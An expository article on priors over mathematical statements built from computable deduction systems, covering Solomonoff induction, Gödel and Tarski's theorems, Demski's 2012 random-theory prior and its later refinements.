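# Computable deduction systems as a basis for priors over mathematical truths, and the question of which statements are meaningful

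## The proposal and the logic it rests on

A computable deduction system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose theorems a computer program can list one by one. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing evidence. The two subjects meet in the question of how confident a reasoner should be in mathematical statements it has not proved. A person or an ordinary machine is presumably a computable reasoner, in the sense that a program could in principle reproduce its thinking. In June 2009, in an exchange with Abram Demski and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the internet mailing list One Logic, Wei Dai suggested roughly that the prior of such a reasoner needs to cover only the truths provable by computable means. Demski thought this was wrong, for reasons that draw on some of the central results of twentieth-century logic.

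### The exchange of 2009

The background was a November 2008 post in which Demski introduced himself to the everything-list, a philosophical mailing list that Dai owned. Demski wanted to know which logic is correct, meaning which logic can refer to any mathematical structure and reason about it. He also objected to the Solomonoff prior, Ray Solomonoff's general-purpose prior for prediction. It is a weighted mixture of all computable ways of producing data, with more weight on shorter programs, so using it means assuming that the universe is computable. Demski argued that an uncomputable universe is at least conceivable and that a universal prior should therefore allow for one.

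Dai (2009) took up the complaint on 28 May in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He shared it but had come to doubt that any prior is truly universal, because an argument modelled on Berry's paradox (about the smallest number that no short phrase defines) seemed to rule out every candidate. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, replied the same day that the complaint rested on a misreading of the Solomonoff prior. On his account, the prior is meant to do about as well as any computable reasoner, and using it requires no assumption about the universe. A physicist may become convinced that the laws of nature are uncomputable, but if she is computable, so are her forecasts, and the mixture already contains them.

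Dai granted that a computable human could not beat the Solomonoff prior at prediction, but wondered about a human who got hold of uncomputable physics and began "thinking uncomputable thoughts". Demski's reservation was that Yudkowsky's defence does not single out the Solomonoff prior as the best, because some uncomputable priors dominate it, meaning they always assign at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability it assigns. By 2 June, Demski had accepted much of Yudkowsky's point. He wrote that if a computable deduction system is powerful enough to imitate any program, then a prior that weights its statements by their length is itself a Solomonoff prior. He still hoped that a prior built from logic would have further merits, such as the ability to recognise a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. He also suggested that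 Yudkowsky's reply might carry over to logic, since using first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there is", commits us only to running the logic on a computer, not to a computable subject matter.

On 10 June Dai asked what corresponds to the Solomonoff prior itself in this analogy. He proposed a language L containing "all truths that can be proved by computable minds". Some truths would lie outside L, but there would be no point in extending L to include them because no computable reasoner could prove them. He asked whether anyone could define L formally.

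Demski replied the same day. He first argued that L is the set of all truths that one can state in finitely many words, since for each one there is a computable system that outputs only that truth. He added that in practice one can always improve a system by adding true axioms, but it is hard to know which axioms are true. He then said that the real problem was the "more basic question" of which mathematical statements are meaningful, or what the universal language is, rather than the widest set of knowable truths. He named set theory and Saul Kripke's theory of truth as possible answers.

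Nobody in the thread took up this second part. Dai and Yudkowsky argued again about whether a computable rival could beat the Solomonoff prior. Dai imagined an environment that works out the predictor's next guess and then does the opposite. Yudkowsky replied that if predictors are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the prior loses at most a fixed amount to any computable rival, whatever the environment. Dai thought this was correct for rivals whose probabilities are computable numbers, but that a computable reasoner might also hold beliefs it can write down but not evaluate, such as a probability of 1/BB(100), where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Such a reasoner could sometimes prove that one bet is better than another without being able to compute the value of either.

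### Sentences, proofs and soundness

A formal language is a set of sentences fixed by grammatical rules, together with an intended interpretation. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, for "the next number after", for addition and multiplication, and for logical words such as "not", "and", "for all" and "there is". Under the intended interpretation, its variables range over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each sentence is true or false. Dai's L is not a language in this sense, because it contains only truths, while a language contains its false sentences as well as its true ones. Specifying which truths belong to L already requires a language in which to state them. Both parts of Demski's answer depend on this distinction between a language and a set of truths.

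A deduction system adds axioms and rules to a language. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has basic axioms for the next-number operation, addition and multiplication, plus induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for every property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether any given sentence is one of them.

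Since a program can check proofs, it can also list theorems. It runs through all finite strings of symbols, tests whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of every one that passes. Each theorem appears eventually. Deciding whether a given sentence is a theorem is much harder, because a sentence that has not appeared after a billion steps may still appear later. If the system were complete, meaning it proved either A or not-A for every sentence A of its language, one could decide by waiting for one of the two to appear. According to the encyclopedia article *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the existence of sets that a program can list but no program can decide is, at a very abstract level, the essence of Gödel's first theorem.

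A deduction system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only sentences that are true under the intended interpretation. Every sound system is consistent, since a contradiction cannot be true, but some consistent systems are unsound. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives an example in an exercise, which adds to PA an axiom expressing in arithmetic that PA is inconsistent. If the enlarged system contained a contradiction, PA alone would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, but it is unsound, because PA is in fact consistent and the new axiom is false. The distinction matters for Dai's proposal because "provable by a computable mind"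 means little unless the mind's system is sound, and checking soundness takes much more than looking for contradictions.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Arithmetical sentences differ in how much searching it would take to settle them. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many times their quantifiers, "for all" and "there is", alternate. The lowest level contains properties that a program can check in finite time.

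| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | No unlimited search | 97 is prime. |
| Σ1 | There is an n such that… | A given program stops (after n steps). |
| Π1 | For all n… | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. |
| Σ2 | There is an n such that for all m… | Beyond some number there are no more twin primes. |
| Π2 | For all n there is an m such that… | Beyond every number there is another pair of twin primes. |
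| Σ3 | There is a k such that for all n there is an m… | For some distance k, there are pairs of primes at most k apart beyond every number. |

The Π1 example is Goldbach's conjecture, which still had no proof when Gaussianos' *El teorema de Goldbach-Euler* (2026) mentioned it in passing in September. For decades, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the primes and has an equivalent Π1 form, was also a standard example of an open Π1 question, until a formally verified proof appeared in November 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes this as an event of enormous historic significance.

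The Π2 example is the twin prime conjecture, about pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Both the conjecture and its negation, the Σ2 example, remain open. The Σ3 sentence is a theorem, which Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 with a distance of 70 million. 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, an interview in China Science Daily, reports that the statistician Su Weijie, working with an OpenAI model, had reduced the distance to 186. Su said that the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved. The example also shows that the hierarchy ranks sentences by their form, not their difficulty. Naming a specific distance removes the leading "there is a k" and leaves a sentence in Π2 form.

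A finite search can confirm any true Σ1 sentence and refute any false Π1 sentence by finding a counterexample. Even very weak systems of arithmetic can carry out these searches. So if someone showed that PA cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would have to be true, because PA could use any counterexample to refute it. This does not work for Π2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture. Finding a pair of twin primes beyond a million settles only the case of a million, and a search that has not yet found a pair is inconclusive because there may be one further on.

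Demski's 2008 post takes the philosophical position that sentences higher up still have definite truth values. He regarded each added quantifier as a potentially infinite number of further cases to check. An undecidable fact then corresponds to an infinite computation, which is well defined even though nobody can finish it. He disliked the alternative view, that our notion of number leaves the unprovable cases unspecified, because it would mean that for some programs there is no fact about whether they ever stop.

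### Gödel's theorem and Tarski's theorem

For every consistent computable deduction system F in which one can do a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a sentence in F's language that F neither proves nor refutes. This is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936.

The proof begins by giving every sentence and every proof a code number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with numbers, and "F proves the sentence with code x" becomes an arithmetical formula, Prov(x), of Σ1 form. The second ingredient is the diagonal lemma. Given any formula A(x) with one free variable, one can mechanically build a sentence D for which F proves the equivalence

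D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ stands for the code number of D. Applied to the formula "not Prov(x)", the lemma yields a sentence G that F proves equivalent to "not Prov(⌜G⌝)". Suppose now that F proves G. The proof has a code number, F can verify that it is a proof, and so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence F also proves the opposite, and F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. But then no number codes a proof of G, which is what the right-hand side of the equivalence expresses, so G is true. If F is sound it cannot refute G either. Gödel's own argument needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency for this last step, and Rosser removed it by using a more elaborate sentence. G has Π1 form, so incompleteness begins very low in the hierarchy.

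G is unprovable in F, but other systems prove it, including the one that has G as an axiom. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* therefore calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that the theorem shows some truths are unprovable in any system. Dai's remark about truths outside L, that "we can never prove any of them", needs a notion of provability that does not depend on the choice of system, which Gödel's theorem does not supply.

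Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem states that the language of arithmetic contains no truth predicate for itself, meaning a formula that applies to exactly the true sentences of that language. The same holds of any richer language of the usual kind. Suppose there were such a formula, Tr(x). The diagonal lemma, applied to "not Tr(x)", gives a sentence λ equivalent to "not Tr(⌜λ⌝)". If λ is true, Tr applies to it, so "not Tr(⌜λ⌝)" is false and λ is false as well. If λ is false, Tr does not apply to it, so "not Tr(⌜λ⌝)" is true and so is λ. Both cases lead to a contradiction, as in the liar paradox, so the formula Tr does not exist.

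Together, the two results give a shorter argument for incompleteness, roughly the one that first led Gödel to it in 1930. The formula Prov defines provability in F within arithmetic, but no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. So for any computable system F, the provable sentences and the true sentences are different sets. If everything F proves is true, then there are true sentences that F does not prove.

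Demski called incompleteness the "little" puzzle and undefinability the "big" one. A missing theorem can be added as an axiom, but no new axiom will supply a missing truth predicate, because the language cannot express it. The usual remedy is to move to a stronger language that contains a truth predicate for the old one. The stronger language has no truth predicate for itself, however, so the same problem recurs at every level. This is a much more serious obstacle than any unprovable sentence for someone who wants a single language that can express all of mathematics.

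### What a prior over mathematics would be

In everyday use a prior covers matters of fact: whether it will rain, or which of two coins is in the bag. Applied to sentences, the ordinary rules of probability require that every logical truth has probability 1, and that when two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. A consequence is that if B follows from A, then B is at least as probable as A, because

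P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

Suppose a reasoner is certain of some axioms. Any theorem follows from finitely many of them, so the reasoner must also be certain of every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs are extremely long. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, shows the oddity. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and reports that the Lean community certified it a day later. A reasoner who was certain of Lean's axioms and obeyed the rules of probability would have given the hypothesis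 probability 1 all along. No mathematician was in a position to do that for 167 years, and it would be strange to call them all irrational.

No program could have met the standard in any case. Suppose a program could compute the probability of each sentence of arithmetic to any desired accuracy, where the probabilities obey the rules and the axioms of F, a consistent system of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, have probability 1. The program could then estimate each probability to within 1/4, accept the sentence if the estimate exceeds 1/2, and reject it otherwise. It would accept every theorem of F, which has probability 1, and reject every sentence F refutes, which has probability 0. Because this procedure is computable, there is an arithmetical formula Acc(x) such that F proves Acc(⌜S⌝) if the program accepts a sentence S, and proves "not Acc(⌜S⌝)" if the program rejects it. By the diagonal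 lemma, there is a sentence D that F proves equivalent to "not Acc(⌜D⌝)". If the program accepts D, then F proves Acc(⌜D⌝) and so refutes D, which means the program rejects D. If the program rejects D, then F proves "not Acc(⌜D⌝)" and so proves D, which means the program accepts D. Both cases are contradictory, so a computable reasoner that is certain of such axioms must either break the rules of probability somewhere or settle for approximations of unknown accuracy.

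A prior over mathematics could help with two kinds of ignorance, and logical omniscience is a problem only for the first. Some sentences follow from what the reasoner already accepts, but the reasoner has not found the proof. The ordinary rules of probability require the reasoner to give these sentences probability 1. Other sentences, like Gödel's G, can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms, and the rules allow them any probability between 0 and 1. Even a reasoner with unlimited computing time would need a prior for this second kind.

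In the 2009 thread, Dai encountered the first kind of ignorance when he considered how his reasoner with uncomputable probabilities would make decisions. It can act when it proves that one choice has the higher expected value, but often it will find no proof either way. Deciding what to do then requires a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which Dai said he did not have. Some days later he made the same complaint about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Dai wrote that humans cope with mathematical uncertainty, so machines should be able to as well, and that they should look for changes that are likely to help even without a proof.

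### Proof, belief and meaning

The exchange treats three separate questions as one: which truths can be proved, which can be rationally believed, and which sentences are true or false at all.

Provability is clearly defined only relative to a system, and a theorem provable in one system may not be provable in a weaker one. For example, Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of numbers always end at zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. With L, Dai tried to remove this relativity by pooling all the computable systems.

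Rational belief already extends beyond what any one system can prove. Most mathematicians work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and trust that it is consistent, although ZFC cannot prove this if it is true. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel argued more generally that nobody can hold both that a system of axioms is certainly correct and that it contains all of mathematics. Whoever sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which is mathematical knowledge that the axioms do not yield. Yudkowsky's defence of the Solomonoff prior also concerns belief rather than proof, since it is about how well a computable reasoner can predict. So does Demski's remark that the difficulty is knowing which axioms are true.

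His question about which statements are meaningful is of a different kind. Almost everyone would agree that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, even if no one ever proves it or has good grounds for a firm opinion. This is less clear for the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all the reals. In 1963 Paul Cohen completed the proof that ZFC does not settle it. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sharply distinguishes this case from Goodstein's theorem and others like it, which mathematicians accept as true, and finds no indication whether the continuum hypothesis is true, false or without a truth value. Before a reasoner can decide how probable the hypothesis is, it has to decide whether the hypothesis has a truth value at all, and a list of provable truths, however long, does not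 help with that decision.

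## Building a prior from a computable deduction system

A deduction system proves some sentences, refutes others and leaves the rest open. To turn it into a prior, one has to assign probabilities to the open sentences. The usual method is to give more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Solomonoff worked this out in 1964 for predicting sequences of bits. Between 2009 and 2012, Demski tried to extend it to logic, where a set of axioms can turn out to contradict itself, a problem that does not arise in sequence prediction.

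### The Solomonoff mixture and dominance

Take a universal machine U, which can run any program, and let coin tosses write the program. Any particular input of k bits then comes up with probability 2^−k. The Solomonoff prior of a finite string x is the probability that U's output begins with x:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^−length(s),

where the sum runs over the inputs s that make U print x, leaving out any input that merely extends a shorter one. A string has a high value if a short program prints it, or if a great many programs do. This is equivalent to the weighted mixture of computable predictors.

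Now let M be some rival predictor that U can imitate after reading a prefix of ℓ bits. The coin tosses produce that prefix with probability 2^−ℓ, and from then on U behaves exactly like M. So for every string x

P_U(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ · P_M(x).

This is dominance, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it in the same form for any machine of the relevant kind. Its importance for prediction comes from the way one keeps score. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that actually came next loses −log₂ p. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the total loss on x is −log₂ P(x). Taking logarithms in the inequality gives

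loss of P_U on x ≤ loss of M on x + ℓ.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, derives the bound this way, showing that the extra loss against a rival is at most the length in bits of the rival's description. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the approach, proves a version for mixtures in general, in which the extra loss against any member is at most the negative logarithm of that member's weight. Neither derivation assumes anything about where x comes from, so the bound also holds on uncomputable sequences, as Yudkowsky argued in 2009.

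Suppose a 20-bit prefix makes U print zeros forever, and the data are a million zeros. The rival that always predicts zero loses nothing, so the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 20 bits over the million. It would lose more than 1,400 bits if it gave each zero a probability of 0.999, so it must give most of them a probability well above that.

No computable predictor can offer such a guarantee against all computable rivals. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by outputting, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit per step. A computable rival that runs the same program predicts the sequence perfectly, so the gap between their total losses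 grows without limit.

The Solomonoff prior avoids this because it is not computable, although a program can approximate it from below. The program runs all inputs for longer and longer and adds 2^−length(s) each time it finds another input s that prints x. The estimate never falls and it converges to the right value, but nobody can tell at any stage how far off it is. Predictions are harder to approximate, since the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such values. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate these ratios from below. Estimates of them still converge, but they may get worse on the way.

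### Theories that contradict themselves

In June 2009, Demski sketched the claim that a length-weighted prior over a powerful enough deduction system is a Solomonoff prior. That September, in *prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) explained the claim and why he was no longer sure of it. One reserves statements such as out(5,1), meaning that the fifth bit is 1, and searches for proofs fairly, eventually following every possible line of proof. A set of axioms then acts as a program that outputs the bits it proves, and shorter sets get more weight.

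An inconsistent set of axioms proves everything, including both out(5,0) and out(5,1). The laws of probability assign probability 0 to a contradiction, so such a theory should have no weight. But no general procedure can establish that a theory is consistent. A program can only add the theory's weight when a result appears and remove it if a contradiction turns up. Demski compared first-order logic to a computer with no "halt" command but with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws everything printed so far. Estimates of the prior can therefore go down as well as up, whereas estimates of the Solomonoff prior never go down.

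The estimates still converge, because each theory's weight can be added to a statement's estimate only once and removed only once. For any N, the N shortest theories therefore stop changing the estimate after some finite time. From then on, the error is at most the combined weight of the longer theories, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Yan King Yin, another member of the list, guessed that the result was equivalent to the Solomonoff prior, because one fixed machine could translate logic programs into ordinary ones. Demski asked in reply how one would translate a contradiction, and left the question open.

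When bits are read in order, the Solomonoff prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the weighted theories give it. This is because, for any theory, there is a program that searches for a proof of the first bit's value, prints that value, and then does the same for each later bit. The program prints what the theory proves if the theory is consistent, and any arbitrary output from an inconsistent theory can only add to the Solomonoff values. Demski's conclusion that a logical prior of this kind cannot strictly dominate the Solomonoff prior therefore still holds, though this does not settle whether richer priors are pointless. The same argument does not give a bound in the other direction, because the Solomonoff mixture includes hypotheses that treat each bit as a coin toss, whereas a theory either proves a bit's value or leaves it open. A prior built from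 theories needs some way of filling in the open bits.

### From bit sequences to logical theories

Filling them in at random would be easy if the result did not have to follow the rules of logic. In *self-referential probability theory* (August 2009), Demski wrote that he wanted a prior based on length that also obeyed the axioms of probability. He published his solution in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012).

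The paper first shows why a more obvious approach fails. This approach numbers all the sentences, lets the nth bit of a sequence record whether the nth sentence is true, and applies the ordinary Solomonoff prior, which the paper calls M. After accepting a sentence A, one updates on the corresponding bit. But M ignores the logical relations between the sentences, so it still gives some probability to sentences that contradict A. Another problem is that the programs in M print their bits in sequence, whereas the consequences of a set of axioms come out in whatever order their proofs appear, and no program can in general sort them by number.

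To separate this second problem from the first, Demski considered programs that print (position, bit) pairs in any order. Such a program may print (40,1) and later (40,0), so he compared three rules for handling conflicts.

| Prior | Order of printing | If a program gives one position two values |
|---|---|---|
| M | In sequence | This cannot happen. |
| M'1 | Any | The earliest value counts. |
| M'2 | Any | The program loses all its weight. |
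| M'3 | Any | The latest value counts. If the value keeps changing forever, the program adds nothing at that position. |

Each prior dominates the one above it, so M ≤ M'1 ≤ M'2 ≤ M'3. M'1 dominates M because printing in sequence is a special case of printing in any order. M'2 dominates M'1 because one can wrap any program in a checker that stops it from writing to the same position twice. M'3 dominates M'2 because a program can imitate being thrown out by printing conflicting values for every position forever. Demski conjectured, but did not prove, that no prior on the list dominates the one below it. M'3 is the most inclusive, but no program can approximate it, even in the limit, which makes its use doubtful. The rule for M'2 is the "self-destruct" command from 2009.

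None of these priors respects logic yet. Following the philosopher Brian Weatherson, Demski required four things of a probability function P on the sentences of first-order logic:

- P0: A sentence that can be refuted has probability 0.
- P1: A sentence that can be proved has probability 1.
- P2: No sentence is more probable than anything it logically implies.
- P3: For any two sentences, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

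The familiar rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 follows from these.

### Demski's random theories

The construction starts with a random generator of sentences. Demski used a simple probabilistic grammar, which builds a sentence from pieces chosen with fixed probabilities. The language has infinitely many predicate, function and variable symbols, numbered p1, p2 and so on. The grammar generates each number one digit at a time, and at each step it either picks one of the ten digits or stops, with probability 1/11 for each option. The number 7 therefore has probability 1/121 and the number 42 has probability 1/1331. Longer sentences are likewise less likely, but every sentence has some chance of appearing.

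From this generator the process builds a theory:

1. Draw a random sentence. If it contradicts itself, discard it and draw again.
2. Draw another. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the process ever keeps it. Demski called this P_L.

The process never stops, but with probability 1 it settles any particular sentence A after finitely many draws, by adding either A or not-A to the theory. Until then, at least one of the two is consistent with the theory, and the generator will eventually produce it. The finished theory also contains its own logical consequences, since no sentence that contradicts a consequence can be added.

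Demski's first theorem is that P_L satisfies all four conditions. P0 holds because the process discards contradictions. P1 holds because a provable sentence cannot conflict with the sentences already kept, and the generator will eventually produce it. For P2, suppose A implies B and A is in the theory. Any sentence that ruled out B would also contradict A, so B must eventually enter. For P3, "A or B" ends up in the theory exactly when at least one of A and B does, and "A and B" exactly when both do. The equation in P3 is then the ordinary addition rule for the probabilities of two overlapping events.

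To see the effect of rejecting sentences, suppose the generator can produce only four: A with probability 1/2, not-A with 1/4, B with 1/8, and "B implies not-A" with 1/8. If A and not-A were the only possible draws, the first one drawn would be accepted and the other rejected, so A would have probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The other two sentences lower this probability because together they imply not-A.

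With probability 1/2 the process draws A first and keeps it. With probability 1/4 it draws not-A first, which rules A out. With probability 1/8 it draws B first. From there, a further B changes nothing, A has half of the remaining probability of 7/8, and either not-A or "B implies not-A" would exclude A. So A enters with probability (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7. The calculation is the same if "B implies not-A" comes first, since B would then be the sentence that excludes A. In total,

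P(A) = 1/2 + (1/8)(4/7) + (1/8)(4/7) = 9/14,

which is about 0.643 instead of 0.667. A loses probability because the process can commit itself to premises whose joint consequence is not-A before either A or not-A has come up.

Following the same draws to the end gives three possible theories. One contains A and B, with probability 9/28. Another contains A and "B implies not-A", which together refute B, also with probability 9/28. The third contains not-A, B and "B implies not-A", with probability 10/28. So P(B) is 19/28, and P3 holds because P(A) + P(B) = 37/28 = 1 + 9/28 = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

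### Approximation and the open conjecture

Nobody can run the process as described, because it requires detecting every contradiction immediately. Demski's approximation limits each search for a contradiction to t steps. To estimate P_L(A), a program starts with an empty list and adds random sentences one at a time, searching after each addition and removing the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction. When the list contains A or not-A, the program records which, empties the list, increases t and starts again. The estimate is y/(y + n), where y is the number of runs that ended in A and n is the number that ended in not-A.

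Demski's second theorem is that this estimate converges to P_L(A). A finite search will find any contradiction, so undetected ones become arbitrarily rare as t grows, while the share of consistent runs does not shrink. In the small example, suppose the program detects immediately that A conflicts with not-A, but needs 100 steps to detect that A conflicts with the pair B and "B implies not-A". While t is below 100, only the order of A and not-A matters, and about 2/3 of the runs end in A. Later runs end in A with probability 9/14, and they eventually far outnumber the early ones, so the estimate approaches 9/14.

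The estimate comes with no error bound, and no other method could provide one. If a program could approximate all these probabilities from below, it could also approximate them from above, because P(A) = 1 − P(not A), and so compute them to any accuracy. The previous section showed that this is impossible for a distribution that assigns probability 1 to enough arithmetic, and P_L becomes such a distribution when conditioned on a suitable finite set of arithmetical axioms. In this respect P_L is less accessible than the Solomonoff prior, which can be approximated from below.

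The finite stages have one advantage over the limit, P_L, which is logically omniscient. A program that has not yet found a theorem's proof treats the theorem like any other open sentence. Demski expected the estimate for a general statement to tend to rise as more instances turned out to be true, although he could not make this precise. Even in the limit, the probability of "for all x, S(x)" need not approach 1 as true instances accumulate. In first-order logic, the truth of S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on does not imply the general statement, because the language cannot rule out objects other than the ordinary numbers. Demski accepted this as faithful to the logic but thought it undesirable in some applications.

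To compare P_L with priors built from programs, Demski encoded bit sequences in logic, with one symbol for the whole sequence and two function symbols for putting a 0 or a 1 in front of another sequence. The probability of a string is then the probability of the sentence stating that the sequence begins with that string. He conjectured that the resulting prior is exponentially equivalent to M'2. Ordinary dominance requires P1(x) > α·P2(x) for some fixed positive α, while exponential dominance requires only P1(x) > α·P2(x)^β, with a second constant β. If β is 2 and P2(x) is 2^−1000, P1(x) may be only about 2^−2000. The extra loss from using P1 is therefore not bounded by a constant and can grow in proportion to the loss from using P2.

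Demski used the weaker notion because logic can encode any computation, but perhaps not compactly enough to keep the overhead constant. For the converse, he imagined a machine that reads random bits as sentences and prints whatever bits follow from them, with M'2 discarding the machine's inconsistent runs. He said the argument was not formal enough to be a proof, and it also has a gap. An endless stream of random sentences contains a contradiction with probability 1, so M'2 would discard virtually every such run, while Demski's process discards only the sentence that causes the contradiction and continues. The machine would have to work differently for the argument to succeed.

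### Drawing programs instead of sentences

No single consistent sentence in the language of arithmetic implies all of PA's infinitely many axioms. A process that draws one sentence at a time must therefore accept infinitely many axioms separately. At every stage, it might draw the negation of a remaining axiom before the axiom itself, so it is not guaranteed to assign positive probability to all of PA's axioms holding together.

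*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and colleagues, 2016) changes the process so that each draw is a list of sentences, possibly infinite, printed by a universal machine that receives random bits. If the entire list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds it. Otherwise, it discards the list. A 300-bit program that prints every induction axiom now has a probability of at least 2^−300 of being the first draw. If the process starts from a weak theory of arithmetic that is consistent with induction, this draw adds the whole scheme in a single step. By the same reasoning, every sentence that is consistent with the starting theory has a probability of at least 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of a program that prints only that sentence.

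No program can check an infinite list for consistency, so the construction again uses an approximation. At stage n, the program considers 2^n random inputs of 2^n bits each, runs the machine on each for 2^n steps, and looks for contradictions using proofs up to length 2^n. There are finitely many possible inputs of this size, so the program can compute the exact probability that a sentence gets in at stage n.

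The approximation has a useful property that the paper calls inductive coherence. Suppose a fast program prints an infinite list of theorems whose shortest proofs quickly become too long to find. The probability that the approximation gives to the nth theorem at stage n still tends to 1, because the fast program is among those that the process samples. Everything on the program's list is a theorem, so the list never conflicts with consistent axioms, and with enough samples the process almost certainly includes it. An approximation that only had to be right in the limit could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof.

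Someone who cannot compute the 10^100th decimal digit of π should presumably assign a 10% probability to its being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues gave this example and saw no reason to expect an inductively coherent approximation to arrive at that probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) later set out an approach of the same name within Demski's framework, partly as an attempt to do better.

### Trouble with frequencies

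An earlier objection of this type concerned the 2012 prior, which draws single sentences. Paul Christiano raised it at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in December 2013, and Hahn wrote it up in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. Suppose the axioms settle nothing about a property φ, and we condition on the statement that exactly 90% of the sentences φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(10^100) are true. With no other information, we would give each of these sentences a probability of about 0.9.

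Demski's process is instead equally likely to draw φ(i) or its negation, so it in effect tosses a fair coin for each of these sentences as it comes up. After about 2×10^99 of them, around half are false, which uses up the permitted 10^99 falsehoods, so all the remaining sentences have to be true. The overall proportion is correct. If the process reached the sentences in a random order, each would also have the right probability, since 20% of them would get a coin toss and 80% would be certain. But it tends to reach short sentences first, so φ(1) stays close to 0.5, and so does φ(c) for any enormous number c that a short formula defines. The prior therefore treats simple cases as likely exceptions to a general trend, even when they have no logical connection with anything else.

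Hahn listed three incomplete ideas for a repair. The first was to choose the coherent prior that maximises a quantity resembling entropy. The second, which he thought most promising, was to condition instead on the statement that a φ(i) chosen at random, with shorter sentences more likely to be picked, is true with probability 90%. The language cannot refer to the weights used for the random choice, so one would have to add symbols for them. The third was to use the fact that one can compress a sequence in which 90% of the entries are true, perhaps by drawing sentences in groups.

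Drawing programs at random creates a different problem, which Demski noticed later. Suppose the data come from a biased coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and the reasoner adds each result to its theory as an axiom. A program survives only if everything it has printed agrees with the results so far. Some programs print a definite result for every toss, with heads in the correct proportion. Their combined weight shrinks exponentially, to about 2^−881 of its original value after 1,000 tosses. A program that prints nothing about the first 1,000 tosses and then gives a result for toss 1,001 has made no errors, and specifying the number 1,001 takes only a few dozen bits. Programs like this come to outweigh the good predictors, even though they contain no information about the coin's bias.

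Demski corrected this argument himself in *Modified Demski Prior Problem*. It works if the reasoner adds the observations as axioms, but fails if the reasoner updates on them by the usual Bayesian rule. The two procedures differ for any prior of this kind. In the small example, if B is an axiom from the start, the process continues from B and A has probability 4/7, or about 0.57. Bayesian updating accounts for all the ways B could have entered the theory, and gives P(A and B)/P(B) = (9/28)/(19/28) = 9/19, or about 0.47.

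For the coin, Bayesian updating removes the advantage of programs that begin late. Such a program leaves the first 1,000 tosses open, so later draws have to fill them in and must also match the data. The combined hypothesis loses weight at about the same rate as the others. The remaining problem mainly concerns the kind of sequence Demski had in mind, an irregular one whose values follow from the axioms, such as the digits of π. The reasoner cannot choose to treat these values as mere observations, because they are already theorems. A program that begins late does not have to predict them, so the question of the 10^100th digit remains.

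### The choice of machine

Every construction so far depends on an arbitrary starting point. One can design a universal machine on which the shortest program whose output begins with ten zeros prints only ones after that. Given ten zeros, the corresponding Solomonoff predictor predicts a one. Young notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

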